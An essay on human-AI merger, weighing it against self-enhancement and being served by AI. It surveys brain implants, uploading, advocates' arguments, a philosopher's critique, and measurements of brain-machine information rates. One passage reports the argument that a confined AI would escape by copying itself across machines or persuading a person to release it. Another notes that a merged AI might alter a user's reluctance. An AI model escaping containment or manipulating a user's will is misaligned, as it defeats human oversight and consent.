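# Human-AI merger as a middle course between enhancing oneself and being served by AI

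## What merger means, and the two alternatives it lies between

Human-AI merger means joining a human mind and an artificial intelligence (AI) so closely that the two think and act as one system. Some technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, propose it as a way for people to keep a place in a world with superintelligence, meaning an AI or any other mind far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Proposed methods range from brain implants to running human minds as software. People already use implants, with measurable results, but the more ambitious methods exist only in theory.

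In *The singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) asked what place humans could have beside machines more intelligent than they are, and named four outcomes: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Under isolation, humans survive but have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side lives inside a virtual world. Under inferiority, humans share a world with the machines and interact with them as inferiors. Under integration, humans become superintelligent themselves, either by enhancing their brains or by moving their minds into computers and enhancing them there.

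Chalmers prefers integration. He argues that inferiority may be unworkable because the machines would run enormously faster than people, and that it could make human lives less significant. He grants that inferiority looks better if the machines value human happiness above everything else, but he would still rather be their peer.

Merger lies between two alternatives. One is being served, in which a person keeps ordinary human capacities while a superintelligence acts on their behalf. This is the most benign form of inferiority. The other is self-enhancement, in which a person raises their own mental capacities and does the thinking themselves. Both self-enhancement and merger fall under integration. Chalmers counts brain implants, and even a brain working in an increasingly sophisticated environment, as ways of enhancing a person. He does not distinguish a person who has become more intelligent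 from one who has joined something more intelligent, a distinction that anyone deciding whether to merge would want.

### One patient, three arrangements

Suppose a physician has a rare inherited muscle disease that no drug treats. She wants a cure and, as a physician, she also wants to understand why it works.

Under self-enhancement, she improves her own mind by genetic, pharmacological, surgical or educational means until she can hold the whole literature on muscle proteins in her head and design the drug herself. The cure may come late, but she understands it and can apply the same abilities to the next problem. However, she still thinks with neurons. Chalmers expects their speed, and perhaps the brain's architecture, to limit any enhancement that keeps a biological core, so beyond some point minds without one would surpass her.

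If a superintelligence serves her, she describes her symptoms and it designs the drug, tests it and has it delivered. She can ask for an explanation, but one simple enough for a human to understand may leave out most of what went into the design. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a whole society in this position. He calls it "post-instrumental", meaning that no practical purpose requires human effort any more, and people have to ask what their lives are for. He adds that human nature would also become malleable in such a world. The two alternatives therefore need not exclude each other, since a person could begin by being served and enhance herself later.

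Under merger, a link joins the physician's brain to an AI that knows biochemistry, so closely that the AI's results reach her as thoughts instead of text on a screen. She wonders which protein fails in her muscles, and the answer comes to her the way a remembered name does. Merger is meant to give her the AI's abilities while she remains the one who wants, thinks and understands. This puts it between enhancing herself, where she would do all the work with her own brain, and being served by AI, where she would be a client outside the work. The description leaves open whether she understands the cure or only feels that she does while the AI understands it.

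### Four degrees of merger

People use "merger" for arrangements that vary widely in how much the machine becomes part of the person. From least to most, these are close reliance on an external AI, a brain-computer interface linked to an AI, gradual replacement of brain tissue, and a hybrid upload.

Merger can mean close reliance on AI, without surgery. Sam Altman, who now runs the AI company OpenAI, wrote in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that people might merge by plugging electrodes into their brains or just by becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He said the process had already begun, since phones tell people what to do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. In this sense, the physician has merged once she consults an AI before every decision. This is a loose use of the word, because she and the AI still exchange sentences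 through a screen, and she can put the phone down. Altman's examples are also strange for someone who thinks a merge is probably the best case for humanity, because in each of them the software directs the person.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or does both. Most people in the technology industry picture this degree of merger. The journalist Ashlee Vance, in *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine feature that shares Altman's title, reports that Silicon Valley uses "the merge" for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists what people hope to get from the link: perfect recall, fast and accurate arithmetic, and high-bandwidth data transmission. The LessWrong post *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* quotes the passage.

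Gradual replacement means exchanging a brain for artificial parts piece by piece while the person goes on living. A hybrid upload goes further by coupling an uploaded or partly uploaded mind to AI modules that were never part of a human brain.

### Reading from a brain and writing to it

Neurons communicate by small electrical discharges, and devices read from a brain by detecting these or the changes in blood flow and oxygen that go with them. Sensors can sit in a cap on the head or inside the skull. Those inside pick up stronger and more precise signals but require surgery. *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a technology assessment by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the usual sequence. The user imagines an action, the device measures the brain signals, software decodes the intention behind them, and the result controls a cursor, a robotic limb or some other machine.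 Every brain is different, so developers have to calibrate the decoder to each user, which AI makes faster. Some devices in development also use a language model to predict what the user intends to say. This speeds up communication, and part of the resulting sentence comes from the model.

Vance follows Noland Arbaugh, paralyzed from the neck down since 2016, who in January 2024 became the first person to receive an implant from Musk's company Neuralink. A robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the region that directs movement, and he can now move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. Vance writes of AI "fused right into his brain", but the device only carries his intentions out to a computer. Brain implants can also let people speak. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports on a man with amyotrophic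 lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, who used such an implant independently every day for two years.

Writing signals into the brain is harder than reading them out. Anders Sandberg, who with Bostrom wrote the 2008 roadmap for emulating whole brains, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* on the ethics of implants that read-out "seems to be much easier to achieve than write-in". But medicine already uses crude forms of writing. *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces* gives the examples of cochlear implants, which give people with hearing loss a sense of sound, and deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes send controlled pulses to a chosen area of the brain, mostly to treat disorders such as Parkinson's disease.

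The finer method is intracortical microstimulation. In *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that surgeons place microelectrodes in the cortex, where they activate nearby neurons with pulses of at least a few millionths of an ampere. In the part of the cortex that handles touch, the pulses produce numbness, tingling or pressure in a particular part of the body, and stronger or more frequent pulses generally feel more intense. In the visual cortex, they produce spots of light called phosphenes. Hu and colleagues caution that the method does not completely reconstruct natural sensation. They describe it as an input that a user can learn, and researchers have trained monkeys and rodents to act on patterns of stimulation that resemble no natural sense.

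A device can also record from the brain and stimulate it at the same time. The 2026 review *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* describes a system by Flesher and colleagues in which paralyzed people steered a robotic arm through electrodes in the motor cortex while other electrodes returned a sense of touch. A two-way link like this would suit the physician, but it would have to carry more than sensation. A speech decoder might one day send her question, but the reply would have to arrive as knowledge of a protein, and tingles and spots of light are a long way from that. Advocates of merger can take some comfort from the animal experiments, which suggest that a brain can learn a code it was not born with.

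### Replacement and uploading

Chalmers describes a method of gradual replacement, not yet possible, that he calls nanotransfer. A tiny device attaches to a neuron, learns to imitate its behavior and connections, and then takes its place, perhaps sending the processing to an outside computer by radio. It repeats this with each neuron until none of the originals remain.

If every substitute does exactly what its neuron did, the physician has the same mind on new hardware and is no nearer to her cure. Chalmers says something similar about copying brains in general, that past a certain point, making the copy better doesn't make it more intelligent. Faster hardware might help her. Otherwise the gain has to come from parts that do more than the originals did, or from an AI connected to the artificial portion. These additions are what make replacement a form of merger, and they also raise the doubt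 about who is thinking.

Uploading means copying or transferring a person's mind into software that reproduces the workings of the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into three steps. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in the living brain to learn how the cells behave. After death, they map the wiring. They fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometers thick, photograph the slices with electron microscopes, and use AI to trace each neuron from slice to slice, with people correcting the errors. Finally, they build a computer model with that wiring and adjust it until its activity matches the recordings. The second step destroys the brain, and no method for the first has yet captured every spike of nearly every neuron in any animal.

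The most advanced brain emulation so far is of a fruit fly. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a software replica of a fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about fifty million connections, driving a simulated body that walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the replica cannot form memories, because the model has no rules for changing its connections in response to experience. A person uploaded with the same limitation could not learn that they had been uploaded. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to State of Brain Emulation's *Research Report* (2025), or some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) sets a budget threshold of $100 billion for a human wiring map, or a little over a dollar a neuron, whereas recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly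 $100 a neuron. The same document identifies the shortage of good experimental data, ahead of hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a brain's output, from an emulation, which does so by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Any model that learns from recordings of a brain may likewise be only a simulation, including the "digital twin" of the human brain that a Stanford initiative hopes to train on five years of new data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that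 the plan's feasibility is in question. If the human half of a hybrid upload were only a simulation of the physician, the system would be an AI coupled to an imitation of her.

### Enhanced human, or AI with human components

An agent is something that has goals and chooses actions to reach them. For any merged system, we can ask whether the human or the AI is the agent, if either is, and there are two competing descriptions.

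An enhanced human is still the agent, and the AI is an instrument or an added faculty. For example, an enhanced physician decides that a disease is worth attacking. She judges which lines of research look promising, drops one because she finds its side effects too cruel, and chooses a drug. She uses the AI as she now uses memory and calculation, but on a vastly larger scale.

In an AI with human components, the AI chooses, and the human part supplies inputs, approval or processing. In the physician's case, the AI picks the line of research, generates the candidates and selects among them. The physician's brain contributes the wish that started the search, a feeling of agreement when the answer arrives, and perhaps some pattern recognition that the AI delegates to it.

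Both systems produce the drug, and both might announce "I found it" in her voice. An observer might not be able to tell which system had spoken, and she might not be able to tell by introspection either, so philosophers have looked for other tests.

A clerk who joins a large bank can truthfully say "we moved the market this morning" but has no more power over markets than before. The physician may likewise have joined a system of superhuman ability without gaining its powers. If so, she has a cure that somebody else found, which a superintelligence that merely served her would have given her without brain surgery. As its client, she would also have remained separate from it and able to refuse the treatment or ask for a second opinion. A system with access to her brain might alter the reluctance that would lead her to refuse.

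Chalmers's reasons for preferring integration also assume that the human part still makes the choices. He wants humans to be the machines' peers, and he expects minds that grow out of human ones to keep basic human values. The human part may make the choices at some degrees of merger but not others, or for some decisions but not others. For example, the physician might still choose whether to have children with a heritable disease but have no say in the design of a molecule.

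## What advocates of merger have said and what their companies plan

Advocates first proposed joining minds to computers as a way to get more thinking done, and only later as a way for people to live with machines that outthink them.

### Licklider's temporary partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped that brains and computers would before long be coupled so tightly that the pair would think as no human brain had ever thought. He took the word symbiosis from biology, and his example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larvae feed inside the tree's ovary, and neither species can survive without the other. Licklider asked for shared computer time and for better computer memory, programming languages and input and output equipment, but he did not propose putting anything inside the skull.

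He had reached the idea after keeping a record of his working hours in 1957 and finding that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. For example, he spent several hours converting six sets of experimental results to a common measure, and then saw what he needed in a few seconds. A computer could do that kind of preparation for him. In the partnership he imagined, humans would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while machines did the routine work in between.

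Licklider placed symbiosis between two other arrangements, which are early versions of the enhanced human and the AI with human components. The first was the "mechanically extended man", whose tools only lengthen his arm or sharpen his eye. The second was "humanly extended machines", which result when engineers try to automate a whole system, fall short, and keep people on for the jobs the machine can't do. He expected the partners' contributions in symbiosis to blend so thoroughly in many tasks that they would be hard to tell apart.

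Licklider also expected the partnership to end. He wrote that symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm for complex technological systems", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily useful thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though the fifteen might be ten or 500. He thought those years would be the most creative in history. He promised that humans would set the goals "at least in the early years", but made no such promise for later.

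### Vinge on amplifying intelligence

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) presented the partnership as one possible route to the singularity, his name for the moment when minds greater than human ones begin to drive progress and people can no longer foresee what will happen. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It might come about because a computer or a network woke up, because biologists improved the human brain, or because interfaces became so intimate that their users would count as superhumanly intelligent.

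Vinge called work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification". He thought it was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because the hardest problems are already solved in human beings. He suggested research ranging from human-computer teams at chess tournaments to experiments that would give animal embryos access to simulated neural structures while their brains were still growing.

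Vinge had hoped that this approach would also be safer, but he couldn't convince himself that it was. Amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", he wrote, because evolution has taught humans to treat competition as deadly. A mind built from scratch might be kinder than one "based on fang and talon". The best outcome he could think of was that humans would become their own successors and treat those who stayed unaltered well. He died in 2024, so he saw the first capable chatbots but not today's AI.

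### Kurzweil and Musk on adding a layer to the brain

Two hundred million years ago, early mammals developed the neocortex, the thin outer tissue of the brain on which human thought largely depends. In his TED talk *Get ready for hybrid thinking*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil (2014) proposed that the next leap would come from connecting the neocortex to computing power in the cloud, meaning remote computers reached over a network.

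Kurzweil has not changed his mind. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a company that wants to send nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and use them, with a magnetic cap, to read and stimulate neurons. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that the company is still experimenting on mice and that the cap it showed was a non-working mock-up. Kurzweil said at the announcement that smartphones and other external devices slow people's access to AI, and that the aim was to merge the phone with the brain.

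Two months later, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) printed Kurzweil's answer to whether people should merge with AI. "We expand how we think", he said. "That's the definition of humans." He already counts AI as an expansion of people because people made it. On this view, it matters little whether the human or the AI makes the choices in a merged system, because he regards both as human.

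Elon Musk's support for merger grew out of a fear he expressed in August 2014, when he posted, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's main system at startup and is then no longer needed. Arena's *The Silicon Man* traces the fear to a 2012 conversation with Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Musk said that a colony on Mars would preserve humanity if disaster struck Earth. Hassabis replied that a hostile superintelligence could follow people there, and Musk had no answer. Arena describes Neuralink, which Musk founded in 2016, as one of his steps toward a future in which humans and AI merge.

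Elon Musk's fullest account of merger appears in an undated collection, organism.earth's *All quotes from Elon Musk’s*. In the best case, he says, "we effectively merge with AI", which becomes a "tertiary cognition layer" on top of the two layers he thinks the brain already has. In his picture, the limbic system, a set of deeper structures involved in emotion and motivation, produces desires, and the cortex does the thinking. Musk holds that the cortex, which people suppose is in charge, spends most of its effort trying to satisfy the limbic system.

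In Musk's account, the physician's limbic system wants her to survive her muscle disease, her cortex looks for a way, and the AI looks much faster. She could end up doing almost none of the searching and the account would still hold, because Musk identifies a person with their wants. But such a system could also be described as an AI with human components. Musk can call it the best case because he thinks people already live like this, with the cortex doing for the limbic system what the AI would do.

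He also expressed a political hope, which he qualified with the words "in theory". He said that anyone who wanted superhuman cognition could have it, and that money would be no obstacle because people would earn so much more afterwards. If billions of people joined, he said, the outcome for humanity would be "the sum of human will".

### Altman's single team

Sam Altman also used the bootloader image in a 2017 essay, where he wrote that people can either start up digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or work out what a successful merge looks like. He believed that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces would all arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first. He worried most about conflict, arguing that two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight because only one can. His remedy was "one team where all members care about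 the well-being of everyone else".

The members of a team, however, usually remain separate agents. This may be why Altman could count both friendship with a chatbot and electrodes in the brain as forms of merging. Either might lead the person and the AI to care about each other, though friendship would not change the person's mental capacities.

Altman has also entertained a far more drastic merge, uploading brains to the cloud. He told The New Yorker in 2016 that this was the "full-on-crazy version" and that he would love it, according to *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026). Torres adds that Altman signed up with the company Nectome to have his own brain uploaded when he dies.

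### McConaghy's plan to outgrow biology

The technologist Trent McConaghy describes the process through to its end in his slides, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He calls the plan "bci/acc", short for accelerating brain-computer interfaces. The slides are undated, but he treats Apple's Vision Pro headset as a current product.

McConaghy argues for merger by eliminating alternatives. He rejects letting AI replace humanity because people want a role in the future. Confining the AI would fail, he argues, because a clever one would spread itself over many machines or persuade a gullible human to release it. He sees no way to slow AI development, and he thinks rules added to a finished model invite endless jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick the model into ignoring the rules. He gives more credit to training good goals into an AI as it grows, and suggests starting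 while it is only as smart as a person. He settles on a "competitive substrate", which would give human minds hardware as good as the machines have.

The plan starts with glasses and headphones that people might buy anyway. Eye-tracking and non-surgical sensors would let them silently send messages and question a language model, and retrieve recordings of whatever they had seen. McConaghy then expects competition to push them toward implants, as healthy consumers envy the performance of patients who received implants for medical reasons. He expects governments to allow the operations out of fear of AI, or smaller, more ambitious countries to allow them first.

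Each user would by then have a silicon "co-brain" with at least a hundred times the storage and computing power of the biological one. At first, the narrow connection between the two would limit the co-brain. As the connection widened, the silicon part would match the brain and then far surpass it. At a hundred to one, biology would supply about one percent of the system's computing power. The slides for this stage include the line "Remember, it's all still you!" The final step removes the biological part and leaves a purely silicon mind.

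McConaghy thinks the person would still be there because people absorb their tools. In this view, a brain interface would become part of its user, as a bicycle becomes part of its rider and a keyboard part of its typist. But a co-brain with a hundred times the user's computing power might decide where to go, which a bicycle doesn't do. The plan resembles Licklider's forecast more than its tone suggests. Both end with machines doing the thinking, which Licklider saw as machines succeeding humans and McConaghy sees as a person's growth.

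### Merge Labs and its founders

Altman's interest led to a company, Merge Labs, which in January 2026 announced $252 million in funding from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video game executive Gabe Newell and others. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* names six co-founders: Altman, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig from business, and Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman from brain research. They want to use ultrasound and added proteins to reach many more neurons than existing implants do, with far less surgery.

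Blania's reasons differ from those in Altman's essay, which concern rival species and who will dominate the planet. If very capable AI is coming, Blania says, people need a way to use it to imagine more, create more and understand things better. He came to believe that a device for this was as important as artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do whatever a human mind can, because "it makes this technology meaningful to us". This is close to the physician's wish to understand her cure as well as receive it.

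Merge Labs will begin with trials on patients who need the technology and hopes eventually to sell it to as many people as possible. Norman says that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum", so a device that restores a lost function can later provide a new one. Blania expects the work to take many years and says much scientific risk remains. The company hasn't explained how it would get the proteins into the brain.

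Altman evidently still wants some kind of merger, since he helped found a company named after it, but he now describes AI differently. In the 2017 essay he described it as a second species and a prospective teammate. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Unlike a second species or a teammate, a tool remains under the control of the people it augments.

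The founders also have money at stake. Altman's OpenAI builds the AI that people would need to keep up with, and it has invested in the company that would help them do so. He is also the main backer of World, an identity-verification project that Blania runs. Musk owns both an AI business and Neuralink. Faster progress in AI makes the argument for brain interfaces more urgent, so each man's AI business helps to promote them. These interests are a reason to check the two men's forecasts of demand and safety against other people's, though they don't make the men's arguments wrong. The reporting has a personal link too, since Core Memory's writer introduced Altman to Norman in 2024.

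### Musk's turn toward being served

Musk's position has moved further than Altman's. In April 2025 he repeated that humanity increasingly appeared to be a bootloader, this time without saying that he hoped otherwise. In July 2026 he told The Economist, in *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, that AI would eventually control almost everything and that he had decided to "look on the bright side". The magazine remarked that this optimism suits a man who sells AI systems and robots. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that by October he was saying humanity might succeed in that role by spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still warned about safety.

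Later that month Musk spoke to his biographer Walter Isaacson. The business site Huxiu carried a Chinese translation of the conversation by the WeChat account AGI 2050. According to the summary in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk said that humans cannot stay in control of machines that think so much faster. He expects a superintelligence to treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them. He hopes that training AI to seek truth and be curious will lead it to find humanity worth keeping.

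On December 1 he described his preferred future in a conversation with Tablet magazine. In an edited translation under the same Chinese title, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he chooses the world of Iain Banks's Culture novels, where superhuman AIs act as friendly guardians and help people flourish. He says even trillions of humans could not match the machines' computing power. He thinks people should remain as a safety backstop, because they are resilient on Earth and nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is. He says technology may greatly raise human intelligence, but he wants the backstop even then. Brain interfaces come up as a way to feed the senses a simulated world.

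Musk, the best-known advocate of merger, has not renounced it in these interviews, and he still has Neuralink. But when asked what he hopes for, he now describes life under friendly guardians. That is a form of being served by AI, one of the two alternatives that merger was supposed to improve on.

### Three arguments and the mergers they require

Three arguments for merger run through these statements.

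Some advocates argue that merging with AI would let people keep up with it, a case McConaghy develops most fully. They assume that AI will far surpass the unaided brain and that minds left far behind will lose their say in the future. A person joined to AI, they reason, would gain ability whenever the AI did and so would keep that say.

In his argument from conflict, Altman assumes that humans and superhuman AI would both want to dominate, and that two species fight when both want something only one can have. If they became one team whose members cared about each other, neither would have a reason to fight.

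Musk argues that merger would spread power. He assumes that superhuman intelligence will determine the future and that a brain link could give that intelligence to anyone who wants it. If billions of people accepted the link, he argues, the future would reflect what all of them wanted.

Each argument requires a different kind of merger. To keep up with AI, people need a connection that carries the AI's gains into their own thinking, which is why McConaghy cares so much about its capacity and why a chatbot would not be enough. To avoid conflict, people and AI need compatible aims, which they might have without sharing any thoughts. To spread power, the link has to be cheap and widely available, and each user has to keep their own wants for the AI to serve. An expensive implant that worked perfectly might let its users keep up with AI but also create the elite that Vinge feared, rather than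 spreading power.

### Torres's charge that merger would end humanity

The philosopher Émile Torres, writing in The Nation in July 2026, thinks advocates are proposing to end humanity in its present form. Torres interprets Altman's promise of tools that elevate people in light of his older remarks about designing our own descendants and uploading brains. An uploaded mind would have no body and would not age. It could share memories and personality traits with other uploads so easily that individuals would merge into a hive mind. Torres concludes that such beings would be a new species, "digital posthumans".

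Torres also asks who would get to join. Technology billionaires already live in gated communities and build bunkers, and Torres expects them to keep the digital afterlife for themselves. Someone would also own the computers that ran the uploaded minds.

An advocate could use the texts above to reply that the charge fits only the most extreme proposals. Blania's customers would keep their bodies, and so would someone who merges only by befriending a chatbot. Kurzweil would say that humans have always grown past old limits, so a changed humanity is still humanity. Vinge hoped that humans would be their own successors and would treat those who declined kindly, which allows for a new species without the loss of the old one. On access, Musk has said that the link would be for anyone who wants it.

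The reply works better for implants than for uploading. McConaghy's plan begins with headphones and ends with no biological part, and it relies on market pressure to move people from the first step to the last. A customer who accepts the first step therefore has some reason to ask about the last. Vinge himself wondered what sympathy a mind that had grown vast could have for the person it used to be. Musk's assurance about access also depends on people earning more after the operation, yet he told The Economist that money will be meaningless within ten years. Even if everyone could afford to upload, a person whose mind ran on a company's servers would depend on that company for their continued existence.

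## Measurements of what can pass between a brain and a machine

Musk argues for merger on the assumption that people think faster than they can speak or type, so a direct link to the brain would convey more of their thinking. Researchers can examine this by measuring how much information, in bits per second, passes through speech, typing, the senses and implants.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty of these answers can single out one thing among 2^20, or about a million. In general, choosing one of N equally likely options conveys log2(N) bits. A predictable choice conveys less. In English, for example, a reader who has seen a "q" learns almost nothing from the "u" after it.

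### How fast people act and perceive

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behavior proceeds at about 10 bits per second. For each activity, they asked how many different outcomes a person could bring about in a given time. They ignored variations that don't affect the outcome, such as how hard a typist strikes a key.

An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, which is two words or about ten characters a second. Each character carries only about one bit, even though a keyboard has dozens of keys, because English is so predictable. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that the typist could produce roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second (2^10 is 1,024). Typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

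Slow fingers might be limiting the typist, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats that separate perceiving from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it. One champion studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Telling its possible arrangements apart takes about 65 bits, so he took in 11.8 bits per second while his hands did little more than turn the cube over. The record for memorizing a shuffled deck of cards works out to 17.7 bits per second, and the record for memorizing ones and zeros over five minutes to 4.9. Ten is a typical figure, but some ordinary activities run several times faster, including reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and recognizing objects at 30 to 50.

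The senses take in far more information than human behavior expresses. Zheng and Meister calculate that the six million color-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. The retina compresses this before sending it to the brain. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch, McLean and colleagues, 2006) estimated the compressed rate in guinea pigs at about 875,000 bits per second from 100,000 output cells, according to Live Science. A human retina has about ten times as many of these cells, which suggests roughly 10 million bits per second. Other estimates range from one million, in the review *The restless brain*, to Zheng and Meister's upper limit of 100 million. Even the lowest estimate is 100,000 times the information rate of human behavior.

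A person who worked at the full speed of 10 bits per second for 16 waking hours would get through 576,000 bits, or 72 kilobytes. In August 2024, Musk said that people average less than one bit per second over a day, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He reasoned that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in that time. He counts each token as one bit, which is too low, but using the typist's five bits a word gives a similar answer. At that rate, someone who speaks 15,000 words a day conveys 75,000 bits, or about 0.9 bits per second over 24 hours. Musk's figure is lower than Zheng and Meister's because he averages over silence and sleep, while they measure people at their fastest.

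### Disputes over the count

Zheng and Meister count only what a person chooses to do. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that their estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that keep people upright and help them recover from a trip. He said including these would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found their argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

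*Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential*, from the brain-implant maker Paradromics, estimates how much information the body's movements can carry. It divides the body into 14 groups of joints, gives each group ten possible positions and samples them ten times a second. One position among ten carries about 3.3 bits, so the total is 14 × 3.3 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. But this assumes that every joint is equally likely to be in any position, and a knee that was straight a tenth of a second ago is probably still almost straight. Counting a typist's keys without allowing for the predictability of English makes the same mistake. The figure of 465 is therefore an upper limit for the movements it describes.

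Paradromics also objects that people want more from a link than completing tasks. Zheng and Meister suggest that a computer could describe scenes aloud to a blind person, since nobody extracts more than about 10 bits per second from a scene. The company replies that reading about the Grand Canyon is different from seeing it. This is a good reason to want a fast visual implant, but it doesn't support the argument that a faster link would let people keep up with AI, because keeping up depends on how fast people can understand and choose.

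The measured rate also depends on what is counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites estimates that speech carries about 39 bits per second when measured by its sounds, but about 13 when measured by its words. That threefold difference matters when comparing speech with typing, but it is small next to the increase Musk hopes for. In the 2024 podcast, he said that implants might reach a megabit (a million bits) per second within about five years, and that without faster communication, an AI would find conversation with a person "like talking to a tree."

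Zheng and Meister call the belief behind this hope "the Musk illusion". They think that because a person could do any one of about 1,000 things in the next second, the person feels able to do them all at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, which is slow enough that he could use a telephone instead. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador agrees that conscious thought may have a built-in limit, and told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it".

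Their prediction goes further than their data. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that all these measurements come from people using natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. Jiang doubts that such a stream is orders of magnitude faster. On this account, people make a few high-level choices each second, such as which face of a cube to turn, and practiced routines in the brain and body supply the detail. More electrodes would pick up more of the detail without speeding up the choices.

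### Scoring a cursor implant

Researchers usually test cursor implants with a grid of squares. One square lights up, and the user moves the cursor to it and selects it. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, describe the standard score:

B = log2(N − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) / time

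B is the rate in bits per second, N is the number of squares, and the time is in seconds. The formula subtracts errors because a typist who hits a wrong key must hit backspace, so each mistake uses up one correct selection. It uses N − 1 instead of N because one square stands for the backspace key.

Neuralink's version of the test, Webgrid, uses a 35-by-35 grid of 1,225 squares. Suppose a user makes 53 correct selections and 3 incorrect ones in 60 seconds, for a net 50. Since log2(1,224) is about 10.26, the score is 10.26 × 50/60, or about 8.5 bits per second. On the 6-by-6 grid that Pandarinath and colleagues used, the same 50 selections would give a score of only 4.3 bits per second, but the larger squares are easier to hit. Scores from different grids are only roughly comparable.

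Pandarinath and colleagues' best participant averaged 3.7 bits per second in 2017. Neuralink's *Play Webgrid* reports that the company's trial participants have passed 10. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that an able-bodied person with a mouse typically manages 8 to 10, and that one trial participant passed 10 in his first week. The participants' scores are Neuralink's own figures and describe its best users, so an average participant may score lower. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* lists the best score at Neuralink as 17.1, achieved by an employee.

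Neuralink's threads enter the brain, while some rival implants rest on its surface. *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding* describes one participant who used a surface implant for 12 days and reached 4.15 bits per second on a grid of 255 squares.

In *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second*, Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2025) tested the Paradromics implant in sheep and reported a much higher rate, the highest for any BCI. According to *SONIC*, the researchers played rapid sequences of tones to the sheep and used recordings from the hearing region of the brain to identify the tones. The sheep didn't have to choose or express anything. The test shows how much information the implant can pick up, which is useful for designing one, but not how fast an animal or a person could communicate through it.

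Even the human cursor tests involve little choice, because the lit square shows the user where to go. Pandarinath and colleagues also asked one woman with ALS to type using her cursor. She typed 31.6 correct characters a minute when copying set sentences and 24.4 when composing her own answers to questions. Deciding what to say probably took some of the extra time. The two speeds aren't strictly comparable, however, because the researchers asked her to keep her hands as still as possible only when she was composing.

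### Decoding speech

The fullest record of daily life with a speech implant comes from the man with ALS in Constantin's article. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes his system. Four arrays of 64 electrodes each record from the speech region of his motor cortex. As he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he is attempting. A language model then finds the most likely words in a vocabulary of 125,000 and displays them on a screen.

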